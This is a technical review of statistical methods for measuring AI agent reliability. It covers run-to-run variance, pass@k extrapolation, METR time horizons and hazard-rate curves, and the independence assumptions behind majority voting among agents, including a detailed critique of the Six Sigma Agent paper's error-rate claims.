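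New tasks cost money too, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs per task is

√( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new task / cost of a run )

With their median ratio, five runs per problem is best if a new problem costs about 73 times as much as a run. Agents may take many steps per task, which makes each run more expensive and lowers the best number of runs. But at least some tasks need a second run, because ρ can't be estimated from one run per task. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task.

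These calculations assume the developer wants to know how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind. If only the existing tasks matter, differences between them are no longer a source of error, and the variance falls to v(1 − ρ)/(Nn). For GPT-4.1, the coin-flip formula gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the same 99, so the coin-flip interval is wrong by a factor of about two either way. Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models and, after allowing for new problems, could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs.

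Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Their calculation covers only the variation between runs on the same 500 repair tasks, so an agent that shows a detectable improvement is better at those tasks but may not be better at others.

### Where the beta distribution fails

The beta model is least reliable when researchers use it to predict results for many more attempts than they have made. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* to forecast success after up to 1,000 attempts. They checked the forecasts against stored results with 10,000 attempts per problem and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods.

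For one of those methods, Schaeffer and colleagues used a scaled beta distribution because they considered the ordinary one too inflexible. The scaled version spreads success probabilities between 0 and an upper limit θ instead of 1, which suits a test where attempts at even the easiest task often fail. But Schaeffer and colleagues based θ on the highest success rate they observed, which Kazdan and colleagues call unprincipled. Kazdan and colleagues worked out how to fit all three parameters together and found that θ did not improve the predictions.

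Neither version allows for tasks that the agent can never solve, because both give zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero. Kazdan and colleagues consider a test in which an agent has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each task in one half and no chance of solving any task in the other, so it will never solve more than half of the tasks, however often it tries.

Suppose a developer runs each of these tasks twice. A beta distribution with α = 0.7 and β = 3.97 gives exactly the right shares of tasks with zero, one and two successes, so it would appear to fit perfectly even with a million tasks. But it predicts that 1,000 attempts at each task would solve 98% of them. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a model with a separate group of impossible tasks, and they recommend giving more attempts to tasks the agent has not yet solved.

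Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the problem is general. With n runs per task, the data determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. These averages give pass@k and pass^k for any k up to n. For larger k, except in special cases, the results depend on the distribution the researcher assumes, and adding tasks does not help. Using stored results, they calculated the range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts that would fit the data from 16 runs per task. The highest rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and test.

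On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the beta-binomial forecast of the failure rate was at least 85 times too low. Nearly all the remaining failure came from one problem out of 127, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The true failure rate was about 0.2%, so the error would hardly affect an average score, but it would mislead anyone who needed to know how rare failures were. Long runs of success are also hard to forecast. An agent that succeeds five times out of five might solve the task every time or 99% of the time, but the probability of 100 successes in a row is 100% in the first case and 37% in the second.

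### Estimates without an assumed distribution

A developer who does not need to extrapolate can avoid the beta distribution, because the variance factor needs only the average and variance of the success rates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) builds on this. It groups attempts into tasks and tasks into scenarios, such as banking or retail, and separates the variance in the same way at each level. It also derives exact formulas for the sampling variance of pass@k and pass^k estimates, so developers can put error bars on these measures as well as on the average.

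Their framework also reveals a common mistake in estimating pass^k. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Many people instead calculate (c/n)^k, which is too high on average. For an agent with 19 successes in 20 runs, this method gives 36% for pass^20, while the unbiased estimate is 0.

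*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the biased method. It gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, but the model solved only 44 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, so the unbiased estimate is 8.7%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are probably too high as well. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each, uses the unbiased estimate. In one setting, a Claude Opus model solved six tasks in all eight attempts, for a pass^8 of 24%. A Gemini model solved more tasks at least once, but none in all eight attempts.

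Milletarì and Kundu used their framework to compare Qwen3.8-27B's results on the same 507 business tasks before and after extra training. The model's average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five scenarios, while pass@20 hardly changed. The training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Some tasks still got worse, including 28 in banking, where 69 improved.

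The framework still assumes that runs of a task are independent once the task's difficulty is known. That is reasonable if every run starts afresh, but deployed agents often keep memories or change shared records. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) restricts its method to fresh sessions for this reason. For example, if a shop's agent saves a wrong refund rule in its notes, it may repeat the error with every later customer. No number of runs from a clean start would reveal this, so the shop would have to test the agent on long sequences of customers without resetting it.

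## Describing agent failure by a half-life

A developer who has tested an agent on one-hour tasks may want to predict how it will do on day-long tasks. One way is to assume that the agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task. Its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then enough to predict its success rate at any length, including lengths nobody has tested. In 2025, this assumption seemed to fit the best-known measurements of how agents perform on longer tasks.

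### METR's time horizon

The measurements appear in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the nonprofit evaluator updates as new models come out. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it can work alone for two hours.

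For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the log-logistic curve. The horizon h is the length at which it crosses 50%, and β determines how steeply success falls around that point.

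METR's site gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new horizons fell within the old margins of error. By May 2026, when METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best agents, and METR now warns on its site that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

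### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. The hazard is the rate at which an agent that has not yet failed fails in the next unit of task length. If it is the same in every minute of human task time, success halves with each additional h minutes:

success rate at length t = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes has about a 1.15% chance of failing in each minute it reaches. It completes a one-hour task 50% of the time and a two-hour task 25% of the time. Its 80% horizon is the value of t for which 2^(−t/60) = 0.8, which is 60 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 19 minutes.

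Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. If the subtasks are independent, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had both been doubling about every seven months, since halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon. It would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

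The evidence for a constant hazard was suggestive. The exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic one, with one parameter instead of two, although Ord compared them by eye and called for a formal test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. The pattern did not hold for people, who succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would then predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

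The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon but a large effect away from it. The table compares three agents, each with a 50% horizon of one hour. The Weibull curve in the last column is 2^(−(t/h)^κ), which adds a shape parameter κ to the half-life formula. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, falls with task length when κ is below 1, and rises with task length when κ is above 1.

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
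|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 36% | 35% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 16% | 9% |

At 80% reliability, the constant-hazard horizon is less than twice as long as the log-logistic horizon. At 99%, it is more than four times as long as the log-logistic horizon and about 17 times as long as the Weibull horizon. If either of the other curves is right, the half-life model therefore overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones.

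### The retraction

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". Another researcher had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord. A better fit alone would have proved little, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

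Most of the agents had a κ of about 0.6, while people had about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard at every task length but about the same κ. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ closer to that of people, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average. Its κ was instead similar to that of other agents, and Ord could not explain why. The reason may be noise, since there were so few tasks per model.

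METR's log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord leaned towards the Weibull, which he considered more plausible in advance. In the actual fits, the two curves differed more at high reliability than they do in the table above, and the Weibull's 99% horizon was about one twentieth of the log-logistic's. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Broken tasks also make it hard to measure, because if one task in a hundred is impossible to pass, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

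Ord revised his view and concluded that an agent's hazard declines as it works through a task. If so, an agent that got through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it had understood the problem. But the Weibull fits come from comparing different tasks, and nobody had followed the agents through any single task.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

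Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of two hours. The agent succeeds on 25% of hard one-hour tasks and 71% of easy ones, or 48% overall. Its overall success rate is 28% on two-hour tasks and 13% on four-hour tasks.

The hazard on each task is constant, but the overall rates make it appear to fall by more than a third. Across all tasks, 52% of runs fail in the first hour, 41% of the remainder in the second, and 33% of what is left in each of the next two. This happens because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that last are mostly on easy tasks.

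Demographers have long known this effect. The frailest people die first, so a population's death rate can level off even while each survivor's risk keeps rising. Demographers define frailty as an unobserved multiplier on a person's hazard. Here it multiplies a task's hazard, making some tasks harder than others of the same length. Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote, noting that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards would have a declining aggregate hazard.

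Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much the mixture hides. In Zhao's model, a task of length t with frailty Z has success probability

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where s sets the unit of time and k describes the hazard within a task. As with κ, a value below 1 means that the hazard falls as the agent proceeds and a value above 1 means that it rises. The two parameters measure different things, because κ describes a curve drawn across many tasks and k describes progress through one.

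Differences between tasks can only flatten the overall curve, so the hazard within tasks must be at least as steep as the curve suggests. Zhao proved that a log-logistic curve with steepness β can arise from any k equal to β or higher, and a Weibull curve with shape κ from any k equal to κ or higher. If β is 0.8, a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2) can all produce exactly the same curve, given suitable mixtures of tasks. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the fitted values for most real agents.

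Ord therefore retracted more than the Weibull fits justify. The fits show that one half-life can't describe an agent's results across all the tasks, but they don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Each task could still have its own constant hazard.

### What a second run adds

Running the same task twice gives information about its frailty, because both runs share it. If the runs are otherwise independent, the probability that both succeed is

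p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The probability that two runs of a task both succeed equals the probability that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same frailty. This relation also holds for averages over tasks if difficulty has the same distribution at every length. If the horizontal axis shows task length in doublings, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k.

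With a constant hazard, k is 1 and the shift is exactly one doubling. In the example with hard and easy tasks, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed in 28% of cases, which is also the success rate of one run on two-hour tasks. For the log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, all three hazards give a 50% success rate in a single run at the horizon, but the probability that two runs both succeed is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2.

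METR's repeated runs of an agent on the same task have the same outcome more often than they would if the runs were independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of "run vectors", the lists of outcomes from one agent's attempts at one task. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of these vectors, compared with about 60% expected under independence. The expected figure is already high because an agent almost always passes very short tasks and fails very long ones. The difference is larger near the horizon. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a fair coin flip, all six runs on a task would have the same outcome only 3% of the time.

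The beta-binomial model describes the same clustering of outcomes by task, but here the amount of agreement also gives information about the hazard. Zhao applied the shift to METR's public data, which cover 170 tasks in the first release and 228 in the second. GPT-5's 1/k in the second release was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.76. Two successes on a task were thus about as common as one success on a task 1.4 times as long, whereas under a constant hazard the second task would have to be twice as long. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that GPT-5's hazard rises as a task goes on.

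Zhao defined frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The interval for 1/k lay entirely below 1 for all five of these models in the first release and nine of the ten in the second. None of Zhao's main analyses gave an interval entirely above 1, which would have indicated a falling hazard. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the single-run horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four. A constant hazard within each task predicts a factor of four.

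The result depends on which tasks are included. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times, none of the ten frontier models in the second release had an interval below 1. Runs launched together may also agree because of a shared machine fault. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear sign of this, but the test would often miss a moderate correlation.

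### Whether a long task begins like a short one

Even if the runs are independent, k describes what happens within a task only under the prefix assumption, which holds that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't test this assumption, because each task has a single length and the grader records only whether the agent finished. If success falls with length, one can always draw a single survival curve through the results as though every short task were the beginning of a longer one. Zhao proved that no analysis of such data can determine whether failures within tasks actually follow that curve.

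The assumption may not hold. A software task that takes a day may involve a larger codebase than one that takes an hour, so the agent has more to read before its first edit. The success rate would then fall with task length even if the agent's hazard stayed constant once it began editing.

Zhao tested the assumption on a task simple enough to check at every step. A model received a starting number and two lists. It had to multiply the number by the first entry of one list, add the first entry of the other, and repeat with the next pair. The 24-step version of each problem was identical to the first 24 steps of its 48-step version. Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each version of a problem eight times. Zhao measured how often the model got all 24 shared steps right.

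| Experiment | Model | Steps requested | Drop on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
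| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Accuracy was lower with the longer task in all four experiments (the replication used two settings). With the recommended settings, the extra failures were concentrated just before step 24. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the 24-step version and 13.4% in the 48-step version.

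A longer task has more steps but also longer lists in its prompt, so Zhao separated the two changes by giving the model long lists but asking for only the first half of the values. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for 11.5 points of the drop, though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. The request for more steps accounted for 1.3 points, and an extra sentence in the instructions seemed to help slightly. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop and the request for more steps for much of the rest.

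The experiments also measured the hazard directly by following each run. If the second half of a 48-step task is no riskier than the first, the chance of completing all 48 steps is at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the pilot, the completion rate was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. This comparison needs no prefix assumption, and it shows that the hazard rose within the run on at least some problems. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the failure rate returned to that of a short task.

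Both effects were present, and end-of-task results blended them. In one comparison, estimating k from final outcomes alone gave 7.5, while applying the same method within runs gave 4.2. A similar bias could explain why the frontier models METR evaluated appear to have a rising hazard.

Zhao wrote down the design and main analyses before seeing each experiment's results but did not deposit the plans with an outside registry, so only Zhao's own records show when they were written. The task is also far from agent work, since it uses no tools, and both models are small. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how badly it fails on METR's tasks. Measuring that would require a benchmark that includes tasks at two lengths with the same opening and records whether each run is still on course at a fixed point.

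### Whether reliability falls faster than geometrically

A constant failure rate implies geometric decay, meaning that each equal increase in task length multiplies the success rate by the same factor. *Beyond pass@1* claims that real agents do worse than this. It tested ten open models on 396 tasks, with three attempts per task. The tasks were divided into four bands by how long they take a human: up to five minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 to 120 minutes, and longer.

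The paper supports the claim with two examples. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the paper predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, in the 30-to-120-minute band. The actual rate was 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, so the paper predicts 0.535², or 28.6%, in the 5-to-30-minute band. The actual rate was 12.1%.

The exponents of 2 and 4 are right only if tasks in those bands are two and four times as long as short ones. Measured by how long they take humans, they are much longer, since even a 30-minute task is at least six times as long as one that takes up to five minutes. For Qwen3 30B, an exponent of 6 gives a predicted rate of 19%, below the actual rate.

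The longest band gives the clearest test because its tasks take at least two hours, at least 24 times as long as the short ones. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks, so a constant hazard predicts at most 17% (0.929²⁴) on the longest tasks, but it succeeded on 79.8%. All ten models beat the constant-hazard prediction in this band, most by more than 30 percentage points. Their reliability fell more slowly with human task time than a constant hazard predicts, as it would if the tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones.

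The smaller exponents make more sense as ratios of agent steps. The paper's example software tasks take about 4 to 6 steps if short, 8 to 15 if medium and 15 to 25 if long. But even with these exponents, only six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, and only two, including Qwen3 30B, did worse than predicted on long ones. Mistral Nemo did better than predicted on long tasks.

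The proposed explanation is also backwards. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the supposed extra decline to errors that cluster together, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if success requires every step to be right, clustering raises the success rate. Suppose each of two steps fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed 81% of the time, but if they always occur together, both succeed 90% of the time. An agent that stays confused after its first error has already failed the task, so its later errors don't lower the success rate any further.

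The results show a weakness in measuring task length by human time. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls. A half-life may therefore be a useful description of an agent's failures in one kind of work but not in another.

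Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, counted steps instead of minutes. Nine models attempted artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, and a geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The comparison did not include Weibull or log-logistic curves. Success often fell abruptly on a task that required following a chain of links with tool calls. For example, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with four links but 20% of the time with eight.

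Mittal also argues that the hazard rises within a run, because accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. But the hazard counts only the first error in a run, while these figures include the steps after it. Because the agents rarely recovered from an error, accuracy would fall over a run even if the hazard were constant.

Studies of failed runs have the opposite problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs in full and locate the first fault that led to the failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. But a failing agent often keeps going, and the extra turns make the fault look earlier as a share of the run. In one run, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The 18% figure therefore doesn't necessarily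 mean that early steps are the most dangerous. To estimate a hazard, researchers also need the successful runs, to count how many agents reached each step without an error.

### Uses of the half-life

The half-life is still a reasonable shortcut near the task lengths at which it was measured. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the three curves in the first table differ by no more than 12 percentage points between 30 minutes and two hours. In that range, developers can use the half-life for rough estimates or as a baseline for spotting unusual results. The rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate is also a useful check on the assumption that an agent with a 90% success rate on one-hour tasks will do as well on a day's work.

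Estimates of the horizon can vary substantially with the tasks and the method of analysis. Zhao's refits of METR's data put GPT-5's horizon at 121 minutes with the first set of tasks and 241 with the second, compared with METR's own figure of 137. Zhao used different weights and exclusions from METR.

The shortcut becomes dangerous when high reliability is required. If an agent has a 50% horizon of a 40-hour working week, its 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant hazard, 8 minutes with the log-logistic curve and 2 minutes with the Weibull. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, agents would reach 99% reliability on that week of work in 22, 30 or 37 months, respectively. A company that plans to leave an agent unsupervised would have to measure the agent's success on many short tasks of the relevant kind, because it cannot be determined from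 any of the three curves.

A developer who simulates long jobs by drawing every failure time from one exponential distribution assumes that the hazard is constant and that all tasks share it. The second assumption is easier to drop. The developer can give each simulated task its own half-life and choose the spread of those half-lives so that repeated runs agree as often as they do in reality. That would reproduce the overlap between runs as well as the average, but it would not test the prefix assumption.

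The tasks also differ from most jobs because they have clear goals that software can grade, and because METR's human experts and agents both start with little background, as a new contractor would. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The same agent can therefore have a much shorter half-life when the standard is whether a colleague would accept the work.

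## Assuming that agents in a group err independently

Errors accumulate over a long job, so some developers have several agents attempt each step and keep the majority answer. An agent that gets 5% of steps wrong finishes a 100-step job without an error 0.6% of the time. If 13 such agents vote on every step, and their errors are independent, the calculated success rate is 99.99%. Developers can calculate this rate without running any agents, but it is only reliable if the errors really are independent.

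### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) presents a system based on this calculation. Patel and colleagues work for Lyzr, which sells software for building agents. The system's name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a job into small actions and normally collects at least five answers to each one from inexpensive models. It then groups the answers by meaning and picks one from the largest group. Patel and colleagues claim that with models that err 5% of the time, the system gets 3.4 actions per million wrong, a 14,700-fold improvement.

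They make three assumptions: the errors of separate model calls are independent, each model is wrong less than half of the time, and models that err don't systematically give the same wrong answer. Under independence, the number of wrong answers among n agents follows the binomial distribution. If n is odd, the vote can fail only when at least (n + 1)/2 agents are wrong. The probability of this is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

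C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

For five agents with a 5% error rate, the probability that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the cases with four and five wrong answers brings the total to 0.116%. Thirteen agents fail only if seven or more are wrong, which happens about once in a million actions. The sum counts every majority of wrong answers as a failure, even if those answers differ, so it doesn't need the assumption about different wrong answers.

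Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors. They suppose that with probability ρ all the agents are right or wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently:

group error = (1 − ρ) × independent error + ρ × p

The last term does not contain n, so adding agents cannot reduce it. It is 0.5% when p is 5% and ρ is 0.1. The table compares the two formulas with the paper's results, in wrong actions per million.

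| Agents | Independent errors | ρ = 0.1 | Reported by Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,158 | 6,042 | 1,100 |
| 9 | 33 | 5,030 | 80 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 5,001 | 3.4 |

A correlation of 0.1 is consistent with the paper's figures. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between different model families and 0.18 between varied runs of one model. They used three models, so at least 22 of the 78 pairs among thirteen votes come from the same model. This makes the average correlation about 0.11. Even at 0.08, their formula gives about 4,000 errors per million with thirteen agents, more than a thousand times the target.

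The paper nevertheless states that a group of eleven agents can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebraic slip. If P is the error rate under independence, setting the group error to 3.4 per million and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (0.0000034 − P)/(p − P)

The published formula has p − 0.0000034 in the numerator, so it gives one minus the tolerable correlation. The correct tolerable correlation for thirteen agents is about 0.00005. For eleven agents, no correlation is tolerable, because their error rate under independence is 5.8 per million, already above the target. With a correlation of 0.99, the group's error rate would be 4.95%, barely better than one agent's.

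### Calculated and observed results

The evaluation covers financial documents, customer support tickets and contracts, with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash as the voters. Patel and colleagues report some results that could only come from running the models, including the share of actions with contested votes (8%, 12% and 14% in the three areas), the added delay and three worked cases. In one case, the system checked an invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract and found an overcharge of $234.18.

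The error rates appear to be calculated, not measured. An appendix states that they "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", but it gives 3.4 per million for thirteen agents, where the formula gives 1.0, and the results for nine agents don't match the formula either. The paper does not report how many actions the system performed, how many it got wrong or how the correct answers were established. It lists the share of whole jobs completed correctly among its metrics but gives no result for it. It also reports p-values below 0.001 for all comparisons, without a sample size. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 3.4 per million would require checking about 880,000 actions, even if the system made no errors.

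The reported votes also conflict with the calculation. The published procedure collects more votes only when the largest group of answers has less than 60% of the votes, so it accepts a 3–2 split. If five agents each erred independently 5% of the time, the correct answer would get at least three votes in 99.88% of actions, and at most 0.12% of actions would need more votes. The paper reports about 11%. Agents may have erred more than 5% of the time, their errors may have been concentrated on difficult actions, or the grouping step may have separated correct answers that were worded differently.

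Asking for more votes only after a disagreement also limits what extra agents can achieve. If three of the first five agents agree on a wrong answer, the procedure accepts it and never consults the other eight. A stricter rule that accepted only 4–1 and 5–0 votes would still allow up to 30 errors per million, because at least four of five independent agents are wrong that often.

Voting may still be worth its cost. At a correlation of 0.1, the formula predicts that using five agents would reduce the error rate from 5% to 0.6%, a large improvement for many businesses. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the models share. However, the evidence doesn't support an error rate of a few per million.

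### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used results from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

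For two agents, the Six Sigma paper's assumption about different wrong answers requires them to agree no more often than chance. Agreement exceeded chance for 97.5% of pairs on Helm and for every pair on the other leaderboard. Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions, since two good models will seem to make the same mistake if the answer key is wrong.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using models from several companies may therefore give less protection against shared errors as models improve. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew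 of no public connection between the two models.

Shared mistakes also affect automatic grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models received inflated scores because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. A developer who uses another language model to check a voting system may overestimate the system's accuracy for the same reason.

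### Independent on each question, correlated across questions

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. They measured each error in powers of ten.

In teams where every agent ran the same model, one agent's deviation from the team's average error on a given problem was almost uncorrelated with a teammate's deviation, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But different models' average errors on each problem had a correlation of 0.83 across problems. A few problems with extremely large or small answers inflate this figure, and more robust measures give correlations between 0.60 and 0.69.

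Both results can hold because one concerns deviations from a model's usual answer and the other concerns errors relative to the true answer. Suppose the true answer to a problem is 1,000 and a model's answers scatter around 10,000. One agent's answer of 12,000 doesn't help predict whether the next will be above or below 10,000, so the deviations are uncorrelated. But it does suggest that the next answer will also be about ten times too high. On another problem, all the answers may be too low. Different models also tend to err in the same direction on the same problems, so their errors are correlated across problems even though no agent influences another.

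In symbols, each error can be written as

error = μ + c + u

where μ is the model's average error over all problems, c is the further error that all its answers to one problem share, and u is the scatter of a single answer. Averaging n answers divides the variance of u by n but leaves μ and c unchanged. For the median model, c accounted for 91% of the variance. By the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which also applies to repeated runs, 30 agents were then worth about 1.1 independent ones. In the actual teams of 30, the typical error was only 1.7% smaller than a single agent's. It would have been 74% to 79% smaller if the answers to each problem had been unbiased as well as independent.

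The same reasoning undermines the Six Sigma calculation even if agents are independent on each action. Suppose each agent errs half of the time on the hardest 10% of actions and never on the rest, so its average error rate is 5%. A majority vote on a hard action is still wrong half of the time, so the group's error rate is also 5%, whether it has five agents or thirteen. The binomial calculation would predict 0.12% for five agents and one in a million for thirteen.

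The correlation between two agents' errors in this example is 0.47, for which the Six Sigma paper's formula for correlated errors gives a vote error rate of 2.4%. This is less than half of the true rate, although the paper presents the formula as an upper limit. The error rate of a vote therefore depends on how the errors are spread across actions, and can't be calculated from just an average error rate and a correlation.

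### What happens when agents actually vote

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) ran votes with 13 open models on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Increasing the team from two agents to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time, while at least one of 30 agents was right on 54% of the problems. The vote seldom benefited from these extra correct answers because it converges on the answer the model gives most often.

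A simple simulation reproduced these results, predicting the vote's accuracy to within 0.5 percentage points on average. It gave each question its own probabilities for the model's possible answers and drew the agents' votes independently. Those probabilities came from the same teams of 30, so the simulation wasn't tested on fully separate data. But the match suggests that a developer can treat the votes of separate agents as independent if the simulation uses a measured success rate for each question instead of one average for all.

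Mixing models helped, but the mixtures did not clearly beat their best members. The best combination of five models scored 83.2% on new questions, while its members averaged about 61% and the strongest scored 86.8% alone. On Fermi problems, a mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than single-model teams, but it was not clearly better than a team made up only of its best member.

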